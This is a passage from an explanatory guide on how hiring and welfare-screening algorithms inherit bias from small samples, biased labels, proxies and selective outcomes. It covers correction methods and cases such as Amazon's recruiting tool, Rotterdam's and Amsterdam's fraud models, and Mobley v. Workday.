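Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe bootstrapping as the most common way to estimate this kind of uncertainty in machine learning. The provider draws many new test sets at random from the original one and checks how much the result varies. This works badly for very small groups. If the tool wrongly rejects none of 20 qualified deaf applicants, the rate is also zero in every redrawn set, so the result looks certain. Yet a tool that wrongly rejects 14% of such applicants overall would reject none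 in a group of 20 about one time in twenty.

### Collecting data where they help

The obvious repair is to collect more applications from group B, but experimental results differ on how much this helps. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed some or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data but kept the group in the test data. They made eight comparisons on seven data sets, covering subjects such as income, credit and medical images. They mainly measured the gap between groups in how often the model recognised true positives, which equals the gap in false rejection rates.

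When the group was absent, the gap grew significantly in only two of the eight comparisons, both between men and women: from 8 to 21 points in income data and from 1 to 6 points in chest X-rays. It shrank from 36 to 29 points in one comparison and did not change significantly in the other five.

This is good evidence that more data will not always close a gap. It is weaker evidence about a tool sold in new countries, because the people the researchers left out came from the same sources as everyone else. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using the result as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend using scarce data on disadvantaged groups for testing first, which fits the sample sizes above. They also found that adding a group with biased labels could do more harm than leaving it out, so new applications need trustworthy labels.

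In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the mixed results. They fine-tuned models on datasets of constant size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not it was fine-tuned on their images, but a skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its fine-tuning data included none from that source. Changing a group's share tended to have a larger effect when the model's internal representations of the two groups were further apart.

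A provider can measure that distance before buying data. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by imaging procedure or camera view raised average accuracy across subgroups by two to three points, while balancing by gender or race did little. For CVs, language or layout might similarly matter more than ethnicity, but a provider would have to test this.

Equal numbers from each subgroup are not always the best target either. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 343 mixes of four subgroups for each of four image and text data sets. Many unbalanced mixes did as well as the balanced one. They also derived a rule for which subgroup to add data from next, and it improved accuracy faster than moving towards balance. They demonstrated this on starting points where their theory predicted a clear advantage,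 so the typical benefit is probably smaller. *Representation Matters* suggests the simpler approach of collecting a small sample first and using its results to plan the rest.

These methods may not work for groups that remain too small or too varied. In Verfassungsblog's *The Limits of Representation* (2026), the human rights scholar Philippa Duell-Piening argues that representative data on disability may be practically impossible to obtain because disabled people differ so much from one another. They are also easy to identify in a data set, and many have good reasons not to disclose a disability. She questions whether the benefits of collecting such data are certain enough to justify the intrusion.

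### Giving existing cases more weight

If the provider cannot collect more data, it can change how much each application counts in training. Importance weighting multiplies each case's error by its group's share in the deployment population divided by its share in the training data:

$$w_B = \frac{0.30}{0.05} = 6 \qquad w_A = \frac{0.70}{0.95} \approx 0.74$$

Each application from group B now has a weight of 6, and each one from group A has a weight of about 0.75. Training then minimises the error for the mix of applicants that employers see.

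The cost is that the result depends heavily on a few hundred people. A standard approximation for the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision, is:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{10{,}000^2}{500 \times 6^2 + 9{,}500 \times 0.74^2} \approx 4{,}300$$

The weighted data are therefore about as precise as 4,300 applications drawn from the right population. If the provider weighted the two groups equally instead, the figure would fall to 1,900. *Representation Matters* found that weighting can help when a group is badly under-represented, but less than starting with a well-composed training set.

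Weighting can also lose its effect in a very flexible model. If the model memorises its training data, its error on every training case is close to zero, so giving some cases more weight changes little. Providers can limit this by stopping the training early or by penalising complexity.

### Balanced sampling and training for the worst-off group

The provider can also change which cases the model is trained on. With undersampling, the provider keeps all 500 applications from group B and a random 500 from group A, and discards the other 9,000. With oversampling, it keeps every application and repeats group B's until the two groups are the same size.

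A more elaborate method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), changes the goal of training. Instead of the average error, it minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{\text{model}} \; \max(E_A, E_B)$$

With rates of 8% for group A and 24% for group B, training would concentrate on group B until the two rates met or group B's stopped falling. If the CVs contain too little information about group B, this may make the tool worse for group A without helping group B much.

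*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared these methods on four benchmarks: photos of celebrities, photos of birds, online comments and pairs of sentences (MultiNLI). Each group, such as blond men, combined a label with another attribute. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Training method | All four benchmarks | Without MultiNLI |
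|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 73.5% | 75.5% |
| Balancing groups by reweighted sampling | 78.4% | 81.3% |
| Undersampling to equal groups | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 81.3% |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three benchmarks, undersampling, which discards data, did at least as well and was much faster. It left 224 of the 4,795 bird photos. So few were enough probably because the models had already learned general features from much larger collections. A ranking tool that starts from a pretrained language model might benefit in the same way, but one that learns only from 1,000 applications may not.

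How the provider chooses the final model matters even more. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average accuracy instead of the worst group's accuracy, the worst group's accuracy fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the method. Different selection methods may explain why results for plain training differ so much between papers. On the bird photos, *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) gives a worst-group accuracy of 69.1% for plain training without group labels, while Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% by using group labels to select the model. A provider with only a few hundred group labels should therefore probably use them for validation and testing.

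Newer methods have added fairly little to this. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a method that learns a weight for each training case. It scored an average of 1 point higher than a simpler method that retrains only a network's last layer on balanced data.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found, however, that the choice between the simple methods of undersampling, oversampling and weighting strongly affected worst-group accuracy but hardly changed average accuracy. In one test by Pan and colleagues, oversampling to equal groups left worst-group accuracy almost unchanged, at 36.6% compared with 37.6% before. Aiming for the mix given by their rule raised it to 54.1%. They report 83.7% for undersampling, but that row must contain a mistake, because it gives the average across groups as 77.7%,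 and the average cannot be lower than the worst group's accuracy.

None of these benchmarks involves hiring, so a provider would have to try several methods on its own data. It would also need to know each applicant's group, which raises data protection questions.

### People who are missing altogether

Weighting cannot add people who are missing from the data. Suppose many group B applicants in a second country trained as nurses abroad, and the original data contain no such nurses. Multiplying zero applications by six still gives zero. Weighting would instead make the 500 applicants from the first country stand in for them, so the shares would look right even though the nurses trained abroad were still missing.

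Synthetic data have a similar limit. A generator trained on 500 applications can produce thousands more by recombining or varying them. That can help if the provider knows which variations should not matter, for example if it rewrites the same CV in several layouts so that the model learns to ignore layout. But the generator cannot reproduce how foreign-trained nurses describe their work unless that information comes from another source. It may also copy the biases in its source data, so the German engineering association VDE advises providers to check synthetic data for quality, bias and representativeness too. Synthetic applicants are particularly unsuitable for the final test, because an error rate measured on them does not show the error rate for the people who will apply.

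### Narrowing the intended purpose

The provider can narrow the tool's intended use instead of changing the data. If all its data come from one country, it can offer the tool only there, and say so in its contracts, instructions and advertising. The law gives it a reason to do this, because under *Recital 122* (Mishcon de Reya), a system trained and tested on data reflecting its intended setting should be presumed to meet the corresponding data requirement.

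This kind of narrowing works best for places and types of job. The provider cannot sensibly exclude group B, because employers have to consider everyone who applies. Narrowing may not help group B in the first country either. If its members make up 5% of applicants there, their share of the data now matches their share of applicants, but the model was still trained on only 500 of their applications and may reject just as many qualified people as before.

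A restriction that exists only in the documentation may not satisfy an assessor either. One expert in *AIReg-Bench* gave a transport system only a moderate chance of complying because its data lacked outlying neighbourhoods, although the documentation had declared suburban areas out of scope. The provider also has to consider foreseeable misuse, such as an employer using the tool for vacancies at a foreign branch. A technical block on such vacancies would be more convincing than a statement in the manual that they are out of scope.

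### The ranking tool after new data collection

Suppose the provider collects 4,100 new applications from group B in the countries where employers use the tool, with labels it has good reason to trust. It adds 2,500 to the training data and keeps 1,600 for testing, about 800 of them from qualified people. It also collects enough applications from group A in those countries to test the tool on 800 qualified people from that group.

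If group B's false rejection rate fell from 24% to 12% while group A's stayed at 8%, the tool would wrongly reject 46 people instead of 64 among 1,000 applicants, half of them qualified. Group B would account for 18 of those wrongful rejections, down from 36. The 12% is assumed for this example, and the experiments above show that the real improvement could be much smaller.

Whether this is good enough depends on the threshold the provider set in advance. If it required 95% confidence that the two rates differ by no more than five points, the tool still fails, because the 95% interval for the measured four-point gap runs from about 1 to 7 points. To bring the upper end down to five, the provider would have to test about 6,900 qualified people from each group. If it could reduce group B's measured rate to 10%, about 700 from each group would be enough, so improving the tool further might cost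 less than proving that a four-point gap is within the limit.

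## How does a system learn discrimination from past decisions?

Collecting more applications from group B helps only if their labels are trustworthy. If the labels come from unfair decisions by recruiters, training pushes the model to reproduce that unfairness. Discrimination can also come from the choice of what to predict, missing information about rejected people, and inputs that reveal a characteristic the provider has deleted.

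### Labels that record biased decisions

Suppose that half of the applicants in each group could do the job. Recruiters invited 80% of the qualified people from group A, 60% of the qualified people from group B, and nobody who was unqualified. The tool's 10,000 training applications then look like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 9,500 | 500 |
| Qualified | 4,750 | 250 |
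| Labelled "invite" | 3,800 (40% of applications) | 150 (30% of applications) |
| Qualified but labelled "reject" | 950 | 100 |

A model that predicts these records perfectly invites 40% of group A and 30% of group B. It makes no errors in either group when measured against the records. However, it wrongly rejects 20% of the people in group A who could do the job and 40% of those in group B, and the provider cannot calculate these rates from the records.

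More data of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the recruiters' behaviour. With 3,000 applications from group B instead of 500, the 95% confidence interval around the 30% invitation rate narrows from about ±4 to ±1.6 percentage points.

The gap between 40% and 30% does not prove bias either. If only 37.5% of group B were qualified and recruiters invited 80% of them, the invitation rate would also be 30%. Both scenarios would produce the same totals, so the provider needs evidence other than the labels to tell them apart.

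St George's Hospital Medical School in London built a system like this in the 1970s, without machine learning in the modern sense. According to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), a medical journal editorial, a member of staff analysed how his colleagues chose applicants for interview. He then adjusted a computer program until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from surname and place of birth, and the program used it in the score. Women and people from ethnic minorities had a lower chance of an interview regardless of their academic record.

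Two senior lecturers alerted the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. The commission found that as many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or race. The parliamentary record, Hansard's *St. George's medical school* (1988), shows that the school accepted that the allegations were proven.

The discrimination at St George's came from past decisions, and the program reproduced it through explicit rules. Anyone who read the program could have found these rules, but many staff did not know what it contained, and those who did failed to report the bias. In the example tool, the same bias might be spread across thousands of learned weights, so reading the code would not reveal it.

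### Proxies for a deleted characteristic

Biased labels do less damage if the model cannot tell the groups apart. Suppose the applications show clearly who is qualified but reveal nothing about group membership. Recruiters invited 3,950 of the 5,000 qualified applicants, so the best prediction for any qualified person is a 79% chance of an invitation. Qualified people from both groups get the same score because the model averages the recruiters' decisions across the groups.

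Real applications contain traces of group membership. Suppose 70% of group B and 4% of group A have a foreign diploma, and having one makes no difference to how well they would do the job. Among qualified applicants in the training data, recruiters invited 257 of the 365 with a foreign diploma (70%) and 3,693 of the 4,635 without one (80%). The model learns this difference and scores applicants with a foreign diploma lower, although it was given no column for group membership.

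The ranking then magnifies the difference. For example, an employer might have 350 qualified applicants from group A, 150 from group B and 370 interview places, the number of people the old recruiters would have invited. The 381 qualified applicants without a foreign diploma all rank above the qualified applicants with one, so all 370 places go to applicants without one.

| Share of qualified people turned down | Group A | Group B |
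|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 20% | 40% |
| Tool that cannot see the diploma's origin | 26% | 26% |
| Tool that can see it | 7% | 71% |

All three approaches turn down 130 qualified people. A real tool uses many inputs, so its scores would rarely follow such a neat pattern and the effect would usually be smaller. But a ten-point difference in scores can become a much larger difference in who gets an interview, and a tool can end up less fair than the people whose decisions it learned from.

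The diploma also improves the tool's predictions of the labels without providing any information about who is qualified. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines this problem in general and challenges the common assumption that adding inputs always improves a prediction. If the label is only a stand-in for the real outcome, an extra input can make the model better at predicting the label but worse at predicting the outcome.

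Removing one proxy may not be enough, because several weak proxies can together strongly indicate which group someone belongs to. Suppose a certain postcode, school and language are each four times as common in group B as in group A, and are unrelated within each group. If 30% of current applicants belong to group B, the chance that an applicant belongs to it is 63% given one of these features, 87% given two and 96% given all three.

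An Amazon recruiting tool seems to have learned to discriminate from past candidates' CVs. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) drew on five people familiar with the project, which began in 2014. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past CVs, which covered ten years and came mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the system was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to treat the terms it had identified neutrally, but this did not rule out other forms of discrimination, and the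 company eventually disbanded the team.

The bias came from past records, but Dastin's account doesn't establish exactly how. A shortage of women among the applicants would not by itself make "women's" a bad sign, because the word would have had no predictive value if the women who applied had been as successful as the men. Either the women had been less successful, or the models rewarded applicants for resembling a typical past applicant. It is also unclear whether anyone missed out on a job because of the tool. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The tool had other faults, such as often recommending unqualified people.

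### A convenient target

A provider can also cause discrimination by building a system that accurately predicts the wrong thing. The best-documented example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for programmes offering extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) uses the algorithm's inputs, its scores and later health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

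The algorithm did not use race. It was trained to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median risk score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. An audit that compared predicted with actual costs would have found little wrong.

The researchers found a disparity when they compared the scores with patients' health. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. This is because less money goes on the care of Black patients than on that of equally ill white patients, with a difference of $1,801 a year for the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles that come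 with poverty, such as transport and childcare, and to distrust and discrimination in the health system. All the patients had insurance, so lack of cover cannot be the reason.

A simulation estimated the effect on selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

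They also trained new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the label. When the model predicted total costs, 14.1% of the highest-risk patients were Black. When it predicted the number of active chronic conditions, 26.7% were. The second model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which was not its main purpose. The people it selected accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the first model.

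This is strong evidence that the target caused much of the harm. Past inequality explains why cost is a distorted measure of need, but the developer did not have to predict cost. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, so the problem was not confined to one hospital.

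The provider of the ranking tool could make a similar mistake by training it to predict, say, salary after two years instead of recruiters' decisions. Salary is easy to obtain and is probably somewhat related to performance. But if employers pay people from group B less for the same work, a tool that predicted salary accurately would rank them too low.

### Outcomes known only for people who were accepted

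Suppose the provider chooses a better target and trains the tool on how well employees perform in their first year. This creates a problem known as selective labels, because performance data exists only for applicants whom recruiters accepted. Recruiters rejected 6,050 of the 10,000 applicants in the training data, including 1,050 who were qualified, and nobody knows how they would have performed.

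The provider could leave these people out or assume that they would have failed. Assuming failure turns the recruiters' decisions back into labels. Leaving them out is better, but the remaining people may be unusual. Suppose recruiters invited people from group B only when an outstanding reference made up for an ordinary CV, and the data do not include references. The data will then pair ordinary CVs from group B with excellent performance, and the model would overestimate applicants from group B. Selective labels can therefore distort the results in either direction, and the data alone may not show which.

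The same problem arises when officials decide whom to investigate. Suppose 5% of young benefit claimants have broken the rules. Officials investigate older claimants at random but young claimants only after a tip-off, and they find violations in 10 of the 40 young claimants they investigate. In the data, 25% of the young claimants broke the rules, so a model may learn that youth is a sign of fraud even if older claimants break the rules just as often.

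From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their estimated risk of fraud, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people in an average year. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues for the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, examines the model, its code and its training data. The training data covered only people the city had already investigated, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud", and did not represent welfare recipients as a whole.

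The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, command of Dutch and caseworkers' subjective assessments, which included comments on people's appearance. It did not use race, ethnicity or place of birth, but the Rainforest Journalism Fund notes that some inputs could be proxies for ethnicity. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has found that selecting people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination.

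The journalists made two copies of the data to isolate the effect of a single input. They recorded everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, left everything else unchanged, and compared the scores. They ran similar tests on the other inputs. The model gave higher scores to women, parents, young people, people with money problems and people who spoke poor Dutch, among others.

These tests show that the model treated such people as riskier, but not whether it was wrong to do so, because Braun and colleagues had no accuracy data for each group. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% better than random selection overall, and an outside expert who examined its performance curve called it "essentially random guessing". For people on the list, an investigation could mean a home visit in which officials reportedly counted toothbrushes, and small errors could lead to benefit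 cuts or demands for repayment.

The harm in Rotterdam probably had several causes. The labels came from a selected group, officials chose inputs that stood in for ethnicity, and the city relied on a model that predicted poorly. It is unknown whether earlier investigators had been biased. The city's code included a check for over-representation of some groups among high-risk cases, but the city confirmed that it had not used this check. The city put the model on hold in 2021, and says it did so after similar internal assessments found bias it could not remove.

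In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, which became a national scandal in 2019, the tax authorities' campaign against parents receiving benefits relied partly on a machine learning model to select whom to investigate. Critics, including the Dutch data protection authority, objected that its inputs included whether a parent was a Dutch national. Nationality therefore entered the decision directly rather than through a proxy or a biased label. Braun and colleagues write that it is still unclear how large a role the model played, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole affair to it.

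### Language models that screen applications

A provider could avoid its old labels by using a general-purpose language model to assess CVs, but such a model has learned from human writing, which contains prejudices of its own. Researchers usually test for these prejudices by changing only the name on a CV and comparing the results.

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested models that measure how closely two texts match on more than 500 CVs and 500 job descriptions from nine occupations. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of the tests and names associated with women in 11.1%.

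Studies of chatbots have found other patterns. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had models score about 361,000 invented CVs. Women received higher scores than men with similar qualifications, while Black men received lower ones. The researchers estimated that these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

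*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that instructions can also affect bias. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a company description and a demand to accept only the best candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. Models could also infer a candidate's background from cues such as a college, and their written reasoning showed no sign of the bias.

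The results point in different directions, perhaps because the models did different tasks or because developers had trained some of them to counteract prejudice. Equality law also protects men and members of the majority, so a reversed bias is still a legal problem. Developers have released many newer models since these experiments. A provider therefore has to test the model it uses, with the instructions it gives that model, and test again when either changes.

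Swapping names also cannot show whether a model undervalues the schools, jobs or career breaks that are more common in group B. If the provider adapts the language model to its 10,000 old hiring decisions, it also reintroduces the biased labels.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading court case on automated hiring has not yet established whether the software discriminated. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the US software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and that every employer rejected him, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). The plaintiffs claim that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces and so reproduces their biases. Workday disputes this. The plaintiffs also argue that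 Mobley's degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, could have indicated his race.

The court rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed claims of disparate impact, roughly the US equivalent of indirect discrimination. It also accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' "agent", because they had plausibly delegated to Workday the job of rejecting or advancing candidates, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains.

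Several rulings in 2026 allowed the case to continue. Judge Rita Lin held that federal age discrimination law covers job applicants, HR Dive reports, and in July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June she let one plaintiff argue that hiring tools can treat signs such as medical leave as proxies for poor health. Maatman, Brown and Underwood note in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she dismissed another plaintiff's new race claim on procedural grounds in the same order.

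The plaintiffs have had less success obtaining evidence. On 29 May a magistrate judge ruled that they could not see Workday's bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data to give legal advice. She also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) advises companies to have lawyers direct such tests so that the results stay confidential. The advice may be sound for a defendant, but following it makes it harder for anyone else to find out whether a tool is fair.

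The plaintiffs asked the court in September to certify the case as a class action. On 10 November, Workday opposed this and asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them, and that employers made the decisions. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. To be a good argument, this would have to compare rejection rates for all applicants, which accounts from people who joined a lawsuit cannot establish. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

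### Are the people it replaces any fairer?

An employer might still prefer the tool because recruiters are biased too. Evidence from British medical schools suggests that human selectors are. Despite its program, St George's had a higher proportion of students with non-European names than most other London medical schools, at 12% compared with 5% at Westminster. Those figures are hard to interpret without data on who applied, but *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied to the UK's 28 medical schools in 1990. It found that applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted, even after accounting for qualifications and some other factors. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors were reacting to names.

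Algorithms can also improve on human decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied how New York City judges decide whether defendants should await trial in jail. Using a simulation, they estimated that an algorithm could reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without an increase in crime, and that gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. Only released defendants could commit new crimes, so the data didn't show what jailed defendants would have done. The researchers addressed this problem, known as selective labels, partly by comparing strict and lenient judges. Their algorithm predicted what defendants did after release rather than what judges had decided.

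*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) compared ways of choosing applicants for interview at a large US firm. A conventional algorithm trained on past outcomes selected applicants who were more likely to be hired, but it selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the firm's recruiters did. Another algorithm, designed to include kinds of applicant it had little data on, improved both hiring rates and diversity.

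Human oversight doesn't reliably remove inherited bias either. In the health study by Obermeyer and colleagues, doctors had a say in who joined the programme, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have given 18.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%. The doctors corrected little of the bias, and selecting patients by predicted chronic conditions would have corrected more.

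A tool can be fairer than recruiters, as the objection says, but the objection is least convincing for a tool that learned to copy them. Such a tool also spreads one pattern of decisions across many employers. Suppose a qualified person from group B applies for three similar jobs, and each recruiter independently has a 40% chance of rejecting them. The chance that all three do so is 6.4%. If all three employers use the same tool with the same cut-off, one low score leads to all three rejections, so the chance is 40%. For someone from group A, whom each recruiter has a 20% chance of rejecting, it rises from 0.8% to 20%. Recruiters often share prejudices, so their decisions are not fully independent and the true increase would be smaller, but an applicant who meets three recruiters still has some chance that one of them will disagree with the others.

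## What can correct bias carried over from past decisions?

A provider can correct inherited bias before training, during training or when it turns scores into decisions. The labels deserve attention first, because most later corrections use them to measure success. Ceccon and colleagues changed a growing share of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative and found that this harmed fairness considerably more than removing the group from the data. Even their mildest setting, 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, had a sizable effect.

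### Choosing another target

The most direct repair is to change what the system predicts. In the health study by Obermeyer and colleagues, replacing cost with chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. Such a change requires different data, not just more of the same, as Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues argue in *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024). For the ranking tool, the new data could be marks on a work sample, given by assessors who do not know whose work it is. The provider should then check the new target against an independent measure, for instance by testing whether the marks predict later performance equally well in both groups.

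The 10,000 old applications contain no work samples, so the provider would have to collect them from new applicants. These applicants must include people the employer would normally reject, or the data would again cover only those recruiters liked. If testing everyone costs too much, the provider can use active learning, in which an algorithm selects the applicants whose results would be most informative.

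Where no better measurement exists, Weerts and colleagues suggest modelling the error in the existing one. For example, if the provider knew that recruiters had passed over 40% of qualified people from group B, it could correct for that in training, but it would first need a reliable source for that figure.

### Judging old cases afresh

Experienced recruiters could supply that figure by reassessing a sample of old applications. The provider removes names, photos, birth dates and the original decisions, and gives each application to two reviewers who work separately. The sample has to include rejected applications because the wrongly rejected people are among them.

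Recruiters rejected 5,700 applications from group A and 350 from group B. Suppose reviewers read all 350 from group B and a random 350 from group A. If recruiters rejected 40% of the qualified people in group B, the reviewers should find about 100 qualified people among that group's rejections. If group B had fewer qualified applicants and recruiters treated both groups alike, the reviewers should find about 38. They could therefore tell these two explanations apart, which they could not do from the original records. In the group A sample they would find about 58 qualified people, which scales up to 950 wrongly rejected people across the group, give or take 220. At ten minutes per reading, the review would take about 230 hours.

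The provider can train on the corrected labels or keep the reviewed applications for testing. However, removing names still leaves clues such as foreign diplomas, and a reviewer who distrusts these will repeat the old decision unless the provider replaces each diploma with its official domestic equivalent. Reviewers can judge only what is on paper, so it would be sensible to check some of their verdicts against work samples.

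### Reweighing the records

A cheaper correction leaves the labels as they are and changes how much each record counts. Reweighing gives a record from group $g$ with label $y$ the weight

$$w(g,y) = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

Each record's weight is the share of records that would have its group and label if the two were unrelated, divided by the share that actually do. These weights are meant to break the link between group and label, whereas importance weighting changes only how much each group counts.

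Suppose the two groups have 1,000 applications each. Recruiters invited 40% of group A and 30% of group B, or 35% overall. The weight for an invited person from group B is then (0.5 × 0.35) / (0.5 × 0.30) = 1.17.

| | Records | Weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, invited | 400 | 0.875 | 350 |
| Group B, invited | 300 | 1.17 | 350 |
| Group A, rejected | 600 | 1.08 | 650 |
| Group B, rejected | 700 | 0.93 | 650 |

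Both groups now have an invitation rate of 35%. With the tool's real mix of 95% group A and 5% group B, nearly all of the adjustment would apply to group B, where each invited applicant would count as 1.32 applicants.

Even with equal totals, the model may still learn to treat equally qualified people differently depending on their group. Suppose 500 people in each group were qualified, so recruiters invited 80% of the qualified people in group A and 60% in group B. In the weighted data these shares are 76% and 65%, so about half of the gap remains. The method can't distinguish qualified people whom recruiters rejected from unqualified ones, so it gives both the same weight.

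Reweighing can also overcorrect. If only 375 people in group B were qualified and recruiters had invited 80% of the qualified people in both groups, the records and the weights would be the same. Reweighing would then create a gap in favour of group B, 83% to 76%, where none existed. Weerts and colleagues make the same objection to methods that equalise selection rates without evidence about how the bias arose.

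### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried reweighing on a system for screening welfare applications. The city gave journalists unusual access, which led to two detailed accounts: Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over this initial screening. It wanted to run fewer investigations, find real errors in a higher share of them, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It also expected to save €2.4 million a year.

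The model was an explainable boosting machine, whose predictions people can trace back to the inputs. It used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Anyone who scored above 0.56 would go to an investigator. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so any unfairness in those investigations could carry over into the model. The city also admitted that the label, "investigation-worthy", was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had this label, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

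The city chose to measure fairness by the share of all people in each group who were wrongly flagged. It aimed to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

The first test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city also checked its caseworkers and found the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

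The city then reweighed the training data by nationality. Among investigation-worthy cases, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one, and did the reverse for the other cases. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group. The city did not try to correct other differences, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened.

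Several bodies that the city consulted, including Deloitte, approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, called on the city to drop the experiment. The Council considered it disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal results by migration background could still hide discrimination against migrant women.

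In the pilot, which Lighthouse Reports dates to June–August 2023, the model screened nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding the applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. The project team wanted about 12 more months to refine the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. The city estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

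Nobody has fully explained the reversal. A threshold set too low for real applicants would explain the excess flags, but not the change in who was wrongly flagged. Chance may have contributed. If half of the applicants were women, a 22% difference would be within the range that chance alone can produce if the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, but just outside that range if it wrongly flagged 20%. The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. According to the Pulitzer Center account, a human reviewed the same applications in parallel, while Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening.

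### Measures of fairness that conflict

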